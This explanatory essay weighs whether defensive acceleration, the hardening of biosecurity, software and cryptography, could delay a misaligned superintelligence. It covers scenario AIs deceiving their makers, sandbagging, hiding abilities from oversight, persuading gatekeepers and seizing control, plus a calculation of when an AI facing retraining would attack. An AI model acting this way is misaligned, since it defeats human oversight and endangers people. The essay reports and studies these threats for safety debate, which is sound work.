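# Does Raising the Cost of Attack Buy Useful Time Against a Superintelligence?

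## Defence that delays an attacker instead of stopping it

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a proposal to speed up technologies that protect people, preferably without putting anyone in central control of them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, put it forward in 2023. The technologies include software with fewer security flaws, cleaner indoor air, early warning of new diseases and infrastructure that keeps running under sabotage. The case for them is easy to make against a criminal or a hostile state, but harder against a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning, persuasion and hacking. Supporters concede that such defences might not stop a superintelligence, but claim that they would slow it down and that people could use the delay to notice and act. Critics doubt that the delay would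 be long enough to matter, or that anyone would use it well. No superintelligence exists, so both sides argue from theory, scenarios and indirect evidence from the behaviour of much weaker systems.

### What a safe rating measures

Safe makers advertise how long their safes can resist a burglar. In the United States the usual rating comes from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a safety-testing organisation, whose standard UL 687 covers burglary-resistant safes. On a typical label, TL-15 or TL-30, TL stands for tool and the number gives the minutes for which the safe must resist an attack with tools, according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says that two skilled testers attack the door with drills, grinding points and pressure devices. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches, barely enough for a hand. For the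 thirty-minute test they also get power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, and Safe & Vault Store adds that they have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

A TL-30 label on a safe stands for half an hour of work, counting only the time a tool is on the safe. A real burglary takes longer because the burglar also pauses to change drill bits or listen for footsteps.

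The TL-15 label doesn't guarantee that burglars will fail, but it is useful because the door only has to hold until the guard arrives. The door gives real protection to an owner whose alarm brings somebody within ten minutes, but almost no protection to one who has no alarm and is away for a long weekend.

Each rating also applies only to a certain team using certain tools on certain sides of the safe. UL (2009), a bulletin to the standard, separates safes that pass an attack on the door and front face from safes that pass one on the door and body, which carry the suffix X6 for their six sides. Heavier classes add torches and then explosives, up to TXTL-60X6. A plain TL-30 rating therefore doesn't cover a burglar who cuts through the back or brings a torch. Much of the argument about superintelligence is over whether such a capable attacker would stay within the limits of any rating that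 people could devise.

### Costs, barriers and two kinds of delay

Hardening means changing a system so that attacking it takes more time, money, computation or risk. For example, fitting an office with air filters and ultraviolet lamps hardens it against airborne germs, because they spread less easily.

Hardening raises the attack cost, which is everything an attacker must spend or risk to succeed, including time, computation, physical resources and exposure to discovery. Much of this dispute concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, which includes an example. In the story, Chinese spies steal an AI model from a leading American company, and the company responds by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres. Its next model is a file of about ten terabytes, and according to a footnote, copying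 it out in the same way would take more than three months. (That works out at under 1.3 megabytes a second.) A thief would need more time and would have to stay hidden throughout. According to the same footnote, the measure does not guarantee protection against a more invasive operation with a billion-dollar budget and a thousand dedicated experts.

The slow connection is an example of friction, a defence that makes an attack laborious but leaves it possible for anyone who does the work. A steel door is another. A hard barrier rests on a mathematical or physical limit that more effort cannot overcome in practice. The standard example is encryption with a 128-bit key. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about eleven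 billion years. The barrier assumes that the cipher has no undiscovered shortcut, which is less safe to assume against an opponent that may be better at mathematics than anyone alive.

A hard barrier also blocks only one route of attack, meaning one complete way to reach the attacker's goal, such as a network intrusion, a pathogen or a persuaded official. For example, a thief who cannot break a cipher can still bribe the person who holds the key.

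Hardening can cause two kinds of delay, and treating them as one muddles the debate. The first, postponement, is how much later an attack first becomes feasible because of the hardening. If an AI would have been able to break into a power grid in 2030, and better software moves that date to 2031, the defenders gain a year whether or not they know an attack is coming. How much postponement they get from making an attack harder by a given amount depends on how quickly the attacker improves. Forecasters usually express that pace as a doubling time, which is the time it takes for a quantity, such as the length of task an AI can complete, to double.

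Attack duration is the time from the first hostile step to an irreversible success. The three months of slow copying and the thirty minutes of drilling are both examples. A long attack duration helps defenders only if they detect the attack while it is under way. Detection time is how long they take to notice the attack, and response time is how long they then take to stop it. The sum of the two must be shorter than the attack duration.

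A measure that makes a theft take longer may not delay its start, and the reverse is also true. If the connection is slow, the theft takes longer, but the thief can still start tomorrow. Repairing the only software flaw he knows about delays the theft until he finds another, but doesn't slow it once it begins.

### Where defensive acceleration came from

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to growing enthusiasm for faster technological progress. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", and a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was winning attention. Buterin shared much of this enthusiasm. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy and wrote that arguments for slowing technology down made him very uneasy. But he disagreed about the direction of progress, arguing that protective technologies would be developed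 late or never if left to the profit motive. The ozone layer is recovering, he wrote, because governments agreed to act, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate for decades and paid for the research.

The "d" in d/acc can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, which means advancing some technologies ahead of others. The emphasis on decentralisation reflects Buterin's fear that AI would let a very small elite control a whole country. Past despots could not watch everybody, so distance and limited attention left pockets of freedom, and he expected AI to remove both limits. He also ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see a dangerous technology controlled by a monopolist or delayed by ten years. Delay won overwhelmingly each time, whoever the monopolist was. The respondents were presumably his own followers, so the polls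 are weak evidence of public opinion, but they help to explain why a programme that began in optimism about technology has room for delay.

Buterin wrote that AI differs from every other technology because it is a new type of mind that might overtake the human one. He warned that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might well leave no survivors. So the question of whether defence is any use against such an opponent has applied to d/acc since his first essay. He returned to the programme in a second essay in January 2025.

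When somebody points out that no defence is perfect, a natural reply is that an imperfect one can still delay an attacker. A perfect defence has to close every route of attack, including those nobody has thought of, because the attacker needs only one. Delay requires only that the routes take more effort than before and that the extra time is worth having. Buterin thinks it is. In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky again in thirty. But that remark is about when superintelligence arrives, whereas hardening has to slow down what it can do after it arrives. Hardening also has to cover every easy route, since an attacker who finds one left open is delayed only by the time that route takes.

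### The attacker in question

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Buterin gives the usual reason this could lead to an attack. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and some protection against being switched off, and the Earth is full of resources and of humans who might switch the AI off. Not every misaligned AI would attack, however. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one AI, Agent-3, that tells its makers what they like to hear but has no larger plan, and a successor, Agent-4, that understands that its aims differ from theirs and schemes to get its way. The dispute over delay is about an AI like Agent-4 but much more capable.

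In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research in 2027 and in the process builds Agent-4. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a memo leaks to the press. An oversight committee votes six to four to carry on because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the government's confidence, runs a growing share of the economy and helps to set off an arms race with China, whose leading AI is also misaligned. In 2029 the two AIs broker a peace under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves its predecessors, though everyone believes it serves humanity. It waits while its factories spread. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray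 once almost everyone carries them, and sends drones after the survivors. The summary of *AI 2027* also describes a second ending, in which the company returns to a more transparent design and a small committee of humans stays in charge.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, meant as a serious guess but only as one path among many. Its writers compare the later chapters, which the argument about delay depends on, to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The title is also misleading. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo, commenting under Buterin's reply, regretted turning down a colleague's suggestion of "AI 2028". Newspapers later misreported how his group's forecasts had changed,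 and the AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again.

The first reason to doubt that delay helps against a superintelligence is how fast it could think. Buterin quotes a figure from the *AI 2027* scenario of a hundred million copies thinking at 2400 times human speed. A footnote to the scenario assumes a more modest average of 200 times for Agent-5 in early 2028, which still amounts to about a century of thought in six months. If the guard takes half an hour to arrive, each copy has four days to think at the lower speed and fifty days at the higher one. But thinking is only part of an attack, and a burglar's cleverness does not make steel give way faster. In *AI 2027*, superintelligences convert factories only about five times as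 fast as the United States and others did in the Second World War. A defence that makes an attacker build or transport something may therefore delay it a good deal longer than one that makes it think harder, which may gain very little time.

An attacker that loses almost nothing by waiting has little reason to give up, unlike a burglar who needs money soon and may abandon a safe that takes too long to open. Agent-5, in the footnotes, cares much more about reliability than speed. Starting to colonise space a few years late would lose it a tiny fraction of what it hopes to gain, whereas a rash move might let humans stop it for good. Consensus-1 holds back for the same reason, and people trust it more with every quiet week.

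Finally, friction works by making an attack take more labour, and labour is this attacker's most plentiful resource. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 by November 2027, and a year later the new industrial zones produce a million robots a month. Unlike a burglar in a UL test, the attacker also controls part of the defence. Agent-4 is already in charge of its own company's cybersecurity when suspicions first arise, and by 2029 its successors advise the governments and help run the armies that would have to respond. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI these enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

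## The case that higher attack costs buy useful time

If one AI can have superhuman tools by 2030, the people it plans to attack could have them too. Vitalik Buterin uses this point against the scenario's ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He notes that even in the version where everyone dies, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, so the victims of 2030 ought to have far better defences than people today. He accepts that many of the countermeasures he describes would be hard to deploy quickly in today's world. But he argues that if the strongest AI in the scenario can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

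He writes that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, whatever anyone does to prepare, and he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly.

### Stopping a germ from spreading

The attack in *AI 2027* needs germs that spread unnoticed from person to person until almost everyone carries them. Whether a germ can do this depends on its basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one.

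Buterin proposes three layers of protection and guesses at the effect of each. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light would cut transmission fourfold. Background testing that tells people within hours that they are infected, so they stay at home, would cut it threefold. Strengthening the immune defences of the airways, even crudely, would cut it by a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction would be a factor of 18, which he gives as perhaps 10 to 20.

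Measles is among the most contagious diseases, with an R0 that epidemiologists usually put between 12 and 18. If it is 15, cutting transmission eighteenfold lowers it to 0.83. A hundred people who brought measles into a city would then cause about 500 further cases before the outbreak ended. Without the protection, and with nobody immune, the same hundred would infect 1,500 people, who would then infect 22,500 more. But a tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would lower the number only to 1.5, so measles would keep spreading.

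This change makes an attack much harder. If each carrier passes the germ to fifteen others, a few releases in large cities are enough, because the victims spread it from there. If each carrier infects 0.83 others on average, each person the attacker infects directly leads to only about five more cases, so reaching eight billion people would mean infecting more than a billion of them directly.

Weaker protection would still slow the outbreak, though it wouldn't prevent it. If the three layers reduce transmission by factors of only 2, 2 and 1.2, the reproduction number falls from 15 to about 3, and the outbreak still grows. Rounds of measles infection are roughly twelve days apart. At that pace, growing from a single case to a million new cases in one round takes about two months with a reproduction number of 15 and nearly five months with a reproduction number of 3.

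These factors are Buterin's own estimates, and he cites no trials for them. Multiplying them assumes that each layer blocks the same fraction of whatever transmission gets past the others. That may be too optimistic, since a patient quarantined at home still shares air with the family. His claim also covers only existing airborne diseases, and a designed germ might be more contagious than measles or survive the lamps.

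Consensus-1, the AI that carries out the attack in the scenario, also needs the infection to go unnoticed until the chemical spray sets it off. PCR, the familiar laboratory test, is little use against an unknown germ because it copies only genetic sequences that the laboratory already knows to look for. Buterin wants sensors that read all the genetic material in their surroundings and flag new sequences. If enough places had them, he thinks it very doubtful that a germ without obvious symptoms could reach the whole world without setting off an alarm. He adds that the sensors would catch an attack combining several germs with chemicals that become dangerous only together. That seems too hopeful, because a device that reads genes would find the germs but miss the chemicals.

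Further ahead, he imagines microscopic filters inside the nose and lungs, and a wearable device that prints and injects a remedy as soon as it detects a new infection or poison. He leaves mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules of life) out of the calculation. He thinks neither weapon could produce the sudden, complete victory that the scenario describes.

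### Software that its owners can defend

Filters and sensors do little good if the attacker can switch them off, so Buterin says his biodefences depend on three conditions. The hostile AI must not control all the authorities in charge of physical security in different places, whether human or AI. It must not be able to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or build some of their own systems from open-source parts. Pessimists, he says, assume the other two have no hope of being met.

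Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, although many security professionals believe that software will always have holes and that the best anyone can do is patch them quickly. He admits that if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, it would find plenty of flaws. Once developers have the same tool, they can run it before each release and fix what it finds, so the attacker has to find a flaw that an equally good search missed. Developers could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. A sound proof rules out a class of errors, however long an attacker looks for them.

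He expects two kinds of flaw to survive. Some arise because people find it hard to state exactly what they want a program to do. Others will remain in software where security matters little, because companies will prefer to use better tools to build new features. He argues that neither kind should let an attacker take over "the thing keeping us alive". His argument is easier to accept for the second kind than for the first, since it may be hard to specify fully what a power grid or a hospital network should never do.

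His evidence for the trend is thin. It is mainly a chart of falling error rates per thousand lines of code, which he got from an AI research tool, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. His second argument does not depend on the chart. He says that if the scenario's hundred million superintelligent copies could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This argument works only if the defenders have some of that intelligence.

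Better tools would also have to reach the machines people use. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an older proposal for decentralised defence, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann pointed out that most of the techniques for building largely secure systems date from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices it has explicit permission to use. These techniques are hard to adopt because an industry worth trillions of dollars is built on other methods. They did not expect a disaster to change this quickly, because frightened organisations would put still more money into the usual methods and regard anything else as experimental. They suggested growing secure systems inside the existing ones, much as building codes let a city reinforce its old houses against earthquakes when the owners renovate, an approach that can work but takes years.

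To defend people against persuasion, Buterin would give them AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He mentions a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for dubious links and rumours. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyst slightly less capable than the persuader. He grants that it would be very hard to get everyone using such assistants within a few years, but if a small number of politicians, civil servants and programmers make the important decisions, protecting them might be enough. Kokotajlo objects that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, or they learn it only when the misaligned AIs are already in a position to interfere.

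### Delay as a bridge

Buterin sees delay as a way to reach a world that is easier to defend. His argument depends on software not always favouring attackers, because otherwise a year's delay only postpones the disaster by a year. If he is right, developers can use that year to find and repair flaws, and builders can use it to install filters, so an attack that becomes feasible afterwards faces stronger defences.

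This is why he says his arguments grow stronger the later superintelligence arrives. He favours both hardening the world against AI and slowing AI down, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware, and he notes that secure chips would help inspectors verify it. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. A powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system for catching attackers and turn it on the people it was meant to protect, but a filter in a school ceiling is much harder to use that way.

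Kokotajlo, whose scenario he was criticising, agreed with much of this. He wrote that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, and that careful preparation could foil any particular plan, including the bioweapons, if a rival company with a trustworthy AI deployed the countermeasures in time. But he doubted that such a rival would still exist by then. He also disagreed about the sheep, arguing that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour is impractical. He thinks the safest course with superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

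### An attack that might partly fail

Defences may also delay an attack by making it too risky. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure could strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, so people need much less than a clean victory.

A simple calculation shows why the AI's position matters. Suppose that an AI values complete control at 100, its present situation at 90 and whatever it would have left after a failed attack at 0. If *p* is its chance of success, attacking is worth 100*p* on average, and so the AI does better to hold back unless *p* is above 90 per cent. More generally, it gains by attacking only when

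*pV* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *W*,

where *V* is the value of success, *L* the value of what remains after failure and *W* the value of carrying on as before. Defences that lowered its chance from 99 to 85 per cent would keep this AI from attacking, even though they would probably lose if it did.

The same defences would be useless against an AI whose present situation is worth only 10, perhaps because its makers are about to replace it, since it would attack at any chance of success above 10 per cent. So the argument applies far better to Consensus-1, which runs much of the economy and can expect to keep doing so, than to an AI that has just learned it faces retraining.

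Deterrence also depends on the AI knowing about the defences, so secret ones deter less. The AI can keep trying to improve its odds while it waits, in which case deterrence postpones the attack without removing the reason for it.

The AI's plan in *AI 2027* has to kill nearly everyone within hours, and it is easy to imagine it only partly succeeding. If a fifth of the population survived, the AI would face more than a billion people who knew what it was. Kokotajlo granted that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, whose writers were under pressure to keep it short and simple. He could imagine something closer to a drawn-out war than a single strike. He still thought humanity would be in a grim position, because the misaligned AI would be the more skilled side and would by then have the trust of its company and the government.

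### Deny, delay and expose

Much of Buterin's case depends on defenders having AI nearly as good as the attacker's. Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy research organisation, start instead from limits that no amount of intelligence removes. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they reject the idea that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, since it would still have to obey physics and some computations would still be too large for it. They hypothesise that safeguards built on such limits might "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions, even if none is perfect.

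This argument uses a method from security engineering. Engineers start with primitives, such as ciphers, which are basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics. They combine primitives into protocols, such as a way for two strangers to agree on a key. Practices are the rules that make a protocol workable for its users. A threat model states exactly what the attacker can do, because without one nobody can judge whether a system is secure enough.

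To show how this would work, they describe two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. AIvan's abilities grow, from finding stored keys at the beginning to inventing new physics at the end, and the defenders add a layer of protection each time:

- They move the keys offline, so that AIvan can no longer find them by breaking into a networked computer.
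- They put the equipment behind Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that weakens the stray radio signals that electronic devices give off.
- They switch to post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematical problems for which nobody knows a fast method, even on a quantum computer.
- Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which they never use again.

Unlike ordinary encryption, a one-time pad can withstand unlimited computing power. Suppose AIvan intercepts six scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into ATTACK and another turns them into DEFEND, and if the key is truly random, both keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore cannot work out from the letters which message Alice sent. The randomness has to come from a physical process, since AIvan might be able to predict the output of a program that only imitates chance.

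Such strong protection is awkward to use because Alice and Bob must first exchange, in secret, a key as long as everything they will ever want to say. According to *One-time pad booster for Internet* (2007), this has kept one-time pads from wide use. The exchange also gives AIvan the attack that the last step leaves open, which is to copy the pad while someone is carrying it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect AIvan to spend more time, computation or energy at every step and to run a greater risk of discovery, which gives the defenders "breathing room" to observe and adapt. They want an attack already under way to last long enough, and be noticeable enough, for somebody to stop it, whereas Buterin's bridge is meant to give the whole world time to become harder to attack.

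### What a 128-bit key can and cannot do

Ordinary encryption shows how little effort a defender may need. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys. Trying them all at 10^18 a second would take about eleven trillion years. An attacker would find the right one halfway through on average, after a little over five trillion years, which is hundreds of times the universe's age of about 14 billion years.

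Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024, so lengthening a key from 128 to 138 bits cancels the gain from a machine a thousand times faster. In practice designers go straight to 256 bits. *Governable AI* (2025) includes a calculation in which each of the world's eight billion people contributes a 128-core processor that tests a key at every tick of its clock. The expected search time is about 6 × 10^47 years, which matches a 256-bit key. The same processors would find a 128-bit key in a little under two billion years.

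A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm could in theory search 2^128 keys in roughly 2^64 steps, halving the effective key length. Doubling the key length restores the original margin, again with very little extra work for the defender.

According to *Governable AI*, cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, provided that the underlying mathematical assumptions are true and nobody leaks the keys. The paper's examples of well-established assumptions include the difficulty of factoring large numbers and of certain calculations on elliptic curves, but mathematicians found in the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. A superintelligence might find a similar weakness in the newer methods.

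The estimate of five trillion years also applies only if the attacker has to try keys. If AIvan steals the key from Bob's laptop, its length makes no difference. A faulty implementation can also leave far fewer keys to try. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, left its software with only about 32,000 possible keys of any given kind. The keys were as long as before, but an ordinary computer could try all of them. Some attackers also get around the cipher by measuring a machine's power use or radio emissions while it works.

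*Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* (2018) disputes the claim, common in that field, that a physical law alone can guarantee secrecy. A Faraday cage, for example, seems to make interception harder but still leaks information. The paper recommends thinking about cost instead: Alice and Bob need protection only against attacks that an eavesdropper can afford. By this standard, most of AIvan's obstacles are friction, and only the ciphers come close to hard barriers. This is good advice against a human spy agency, whose budget outsiders can estimate, but nobody knows what limit to assume for a superintelligence.

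### Air gaps, new science and the people in between

Critics of the RAND proposal answer that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The usual example is the air gap, which keeps a computer off every outside network. Stuxnet, a hostile program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, is thought to have crossed one on a USB stick. Restricting an AI's connection has a similar weakness, since a password or a short command is only a few bytes. If a superintelligence can manipulate the people in charge of a cipher or a shielded room, it doesn't need to break either.

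Stuxnet gives some support to both sides. The air gap didn't protect the centrifuges, but it helped force the attackers into a long, specialised operation. Security researchers eventually found the program and took it apart. In RAND's terms, the gap failed to deny the attack, probably delayed it, and may have helped expose it, though too late for many of the machines. But Peterson and colleagues note that once people understood how Stuxnet worked, less skilled attackers could reuse parts they could never have built themselves.

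Another difficulty is that security engineers have to test and retest safeguards as threats change, which may take years. If AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in months, much of the hardening would have to be in place before anyone knew exactly which threats it had to stop. It would also have to cover power stations, water supplies, weapons, food production and self-driving cars, since an attacker could use any of them, and it is hard to see how every one could get its own layers of equipment and trusted staff.

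Nobody designing a fortress in 1900 could have planned for the atomic bomb. An AI that made a comparable scientific discovery, or that gained a foothold in space and steered a large object towards the Earth, would not need to read Alice's messages. Encryption protects information, so RAND's limits on computation offer little help against an attack that doesn't require learning a secret.

Yet the same critics see a large advantage in defences that protect the target itself. Training an AI to be safe protects people only from that AI, and someone with a copy of a powerful open model can remove that training. Hardened infrastructure would resist attacks by a misaligned AI, an obedient AI controlled by a dictator, or a copy altered by a criminal.

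Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people whom an AI might manipulate as a side channel, a way around the protocol. They argue that an AI cannot count on persuading anybody, because each attempt might fail and the person might report it. They therefore recommend requiring several people to approve an important action, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds a useful part of it. Their full report goes further, claiming that a chain of people can make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small.

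Requiring AIvan to persuade five people offers less protection if it is very persuasive. If it has an even chance with each person, it persuades all five about 3 per cent of the time. If it can persuade nine people out of ten, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. In the other 41 per cent of cases, at least one person refuses and can raise the alarm, and that risk may put off the kind of cautious AI Buterin hopes to deter.

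There is a little evidence about the odds with a single gatekeeper. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade human volunteers, through typed messages, to let him out. He often succeeded, though some volunteers refused. Yudkowsky is human and the volunteers knew it was a game, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would do against a superintelligence with real stakes.

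Multiplying the odds also assumes that the five people decide independently. If all five officials rely on the same AI adviser or take orders from the same superior, AIvan may need to persuade only that adviser or superior. Keeping their decisions independent requires different advisers, different chains of command and some reason for each official to be suspicious, all in place before AIvan first approaches any of them.

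## The case that a superintelligence would make the delay worthless

Critics of defensive acceleration make four arguments. The first is that hardening against intruders never delays a misaligned AI if people have already given it the access it needs. The second is that defences don't delay an AI that designed them and left itself a way through. The third is that if the AI can switch to another route of attack, the delay is only the extra time that route takes, which could be years or nothing. The fourth is that even if defences held for a while, the delay wouldn't save anyone, because the AI could still win a war.

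### Another way in

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. In a page of the book's online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they accept that more time could improve people's defences a little. They consider two obvious measures, screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing the security of the internet.

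Laboratories make DNA to order, so an attacker could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Even if regulators made every American laboratory refuse, one in another country might fill the order for a high enough price. Screening orders against a list of forbidden viruses such as smallpox would miss a new one. A program that predicted what an unfamiliar sequence does would be better, but a clever enough AI might fool it. Network security has similar gaps. Large companies may use AI to protect their networks, while the American telephone network remains so easy to hack that foreign spies can listen to officials' calls.

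Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that closing both routes would not change the outcome in the long run. A superintelligence could do harm through any channel it can use to do good. It could start a religion, or buy robots and direct them to build a secret laboratory. They think it would most likely use a channel that nobody today can anticipate. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, commented under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay that a superintelligence's chosen method would probably be better than any specific plan people come up with. If so, showing that the bioweapon in *AI 2027* might fail is only weak evidence that people would survive.

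*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether friendly AIs could hold off hostile ones, uses the term "single domain theorem" to mean that an attacker needs only one open route. In its example, an AI escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Air filters would not stop any of those steps.

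Substitution cancels the delay completely only if the AI has more than one route to its goal, finds one that the defenders left open, and can complete it about as quickly as the one they closed. A superintelligence may well find an open route, but it is much less clear that the route would be as quick. A religion takes time to win followers and has to recruit them where other people can see. A secret laboratory needs a building, electricity, deliveries, and robots that somebody has to sell. Presumably the AI would prefer to order the DNA from a commercial laboratory, so closing that route would delay it somewhat.

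It is harder to say this about a route nobody has foreseen, because nobody can estimate what it would require. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligence is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment. If he is right, a new kind of weapon would need tests, which take time and equipment. Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own case requires only that AI keep becoming more intelligent, as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, until it passes people. That is a good answer to doubts that AI can become more intelligent than people, but greater intelligence doesn't by itself remove the need for experiments. An AI might still need fewer of them or pass them off as ordinary research.

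Unforeseen attacks may also share steps with familiar ones. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, most attack routes involve exploiting flaws in computer systems, manipulating people and acquiring resources. Defenders who watch for these steps might therefore catch an attack without having guessed its final form. The essay gives the example of LogiCore-7, an imaginary AI that passes its safety tests although it secretly wants control of the network it runs on. It hides copies of itself in neighbouring systems, calling them a precaution against faults, and breaks into the control systems of partner warehouses. Routine behaviour checks find nothing wrong, but security software and a separate monitoring system detect a pattern across many small actions, and a crisis centre shuts the AI down.

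The story illustrates how later layers of defence could make up for a failed one, but it isn't evidence that they would, because its writers decided who would win. LogiCore-7 is also much weaker than a superintelligence. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present and computer security as moderately favouring them, and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, thinks the book hasn't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and perhaps can't.

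Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can realistically stop a rogue superintelligence only before anyone creates it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now also puts most weight on the period before superintelligence. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buterin agrees with these critics that time before superintelligence is valuable, but disagrees about whether hardening would gain much more time once superintelligence exists.

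### An AI that people already trust

A TL-30 safe may resist power saws for half an hour, but an employee who knows the combination can open it in seconds. Kokotajlo thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be more like that employee than a burglar. An AI as trusted as Agent-5 in *AI 2027* doesn't have to break into the power grid or the army's computers if officials have asked it to run them.

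*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, explains why people might hand over so much. Karnofsky expects companies to create huge numbers of AIs and put them to work throughout the economy for profit. Some would advise executives, and others might operate robots or military drones. If those AIs wanted to overthrow humanity, they could mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grew, much as future rebels in a civil war avoid hopeless early attacks.

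Such AIs would eventually need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They could set one up without an obvious break-in. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, so that everything officially belonged to people. Or the AIs could stay in their company's own data centre and all appear to be working for the company. They might also help people manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Most of this would look like normal business, and hardening against outsiders would do little to prevent it.

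This argument assumes that the AI can keep people's trust until it is ready. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out under the repost that the AIs in the scenario must therefore keep people from finding a reliable test for whether an AI is misaligned. If the AIs have learned to read the inner workings of systems like themselves, they must hide that ability too, perhaps for a long time. He thinks a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people. An organisation that found such a test in time could take back the access it had given the AI.

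Trust also helps the AI get past some defences more than others. It can make passwords, locked doors and official approvals useless, because the AI either holds the authority or advises the person who does. But a germicidal lamp kills germs whether or not people trust the AI. To get past it, the AI has to persuade people to switch it off, design a germ that survives it, or make sure nobody installs it. Even Consensus-1, which everyone trusts in the scenario, has to wait for its factories. So access that people have already granted stops defences against intruders from delaying the AI, but not necessarily physical defences like the lamp, unless the AI also decides which physical defences people get.

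### Defences designed by the attacker

In *AI 2027*, the superintelligence decides which defences get built. Demski objected that Buterin's defences would nearly all come from AI, and that by then the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If a defence would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo made the same objection to the wearable device that prints remedies, since he expected misaligned superintelligences to absorb or put out of business any rival company that might have developed it.

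Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might take over, doubted that the AIs could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being noticed. He argued that if people saw that the AI had missed an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop sandbagging, and the training might also remove the misalignment. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could sponsor many impressive protective projects and leave out only those that would stop it. He argued that the omissions wouldn't look like proof of bad intentions because people disagree about which projects matter most.

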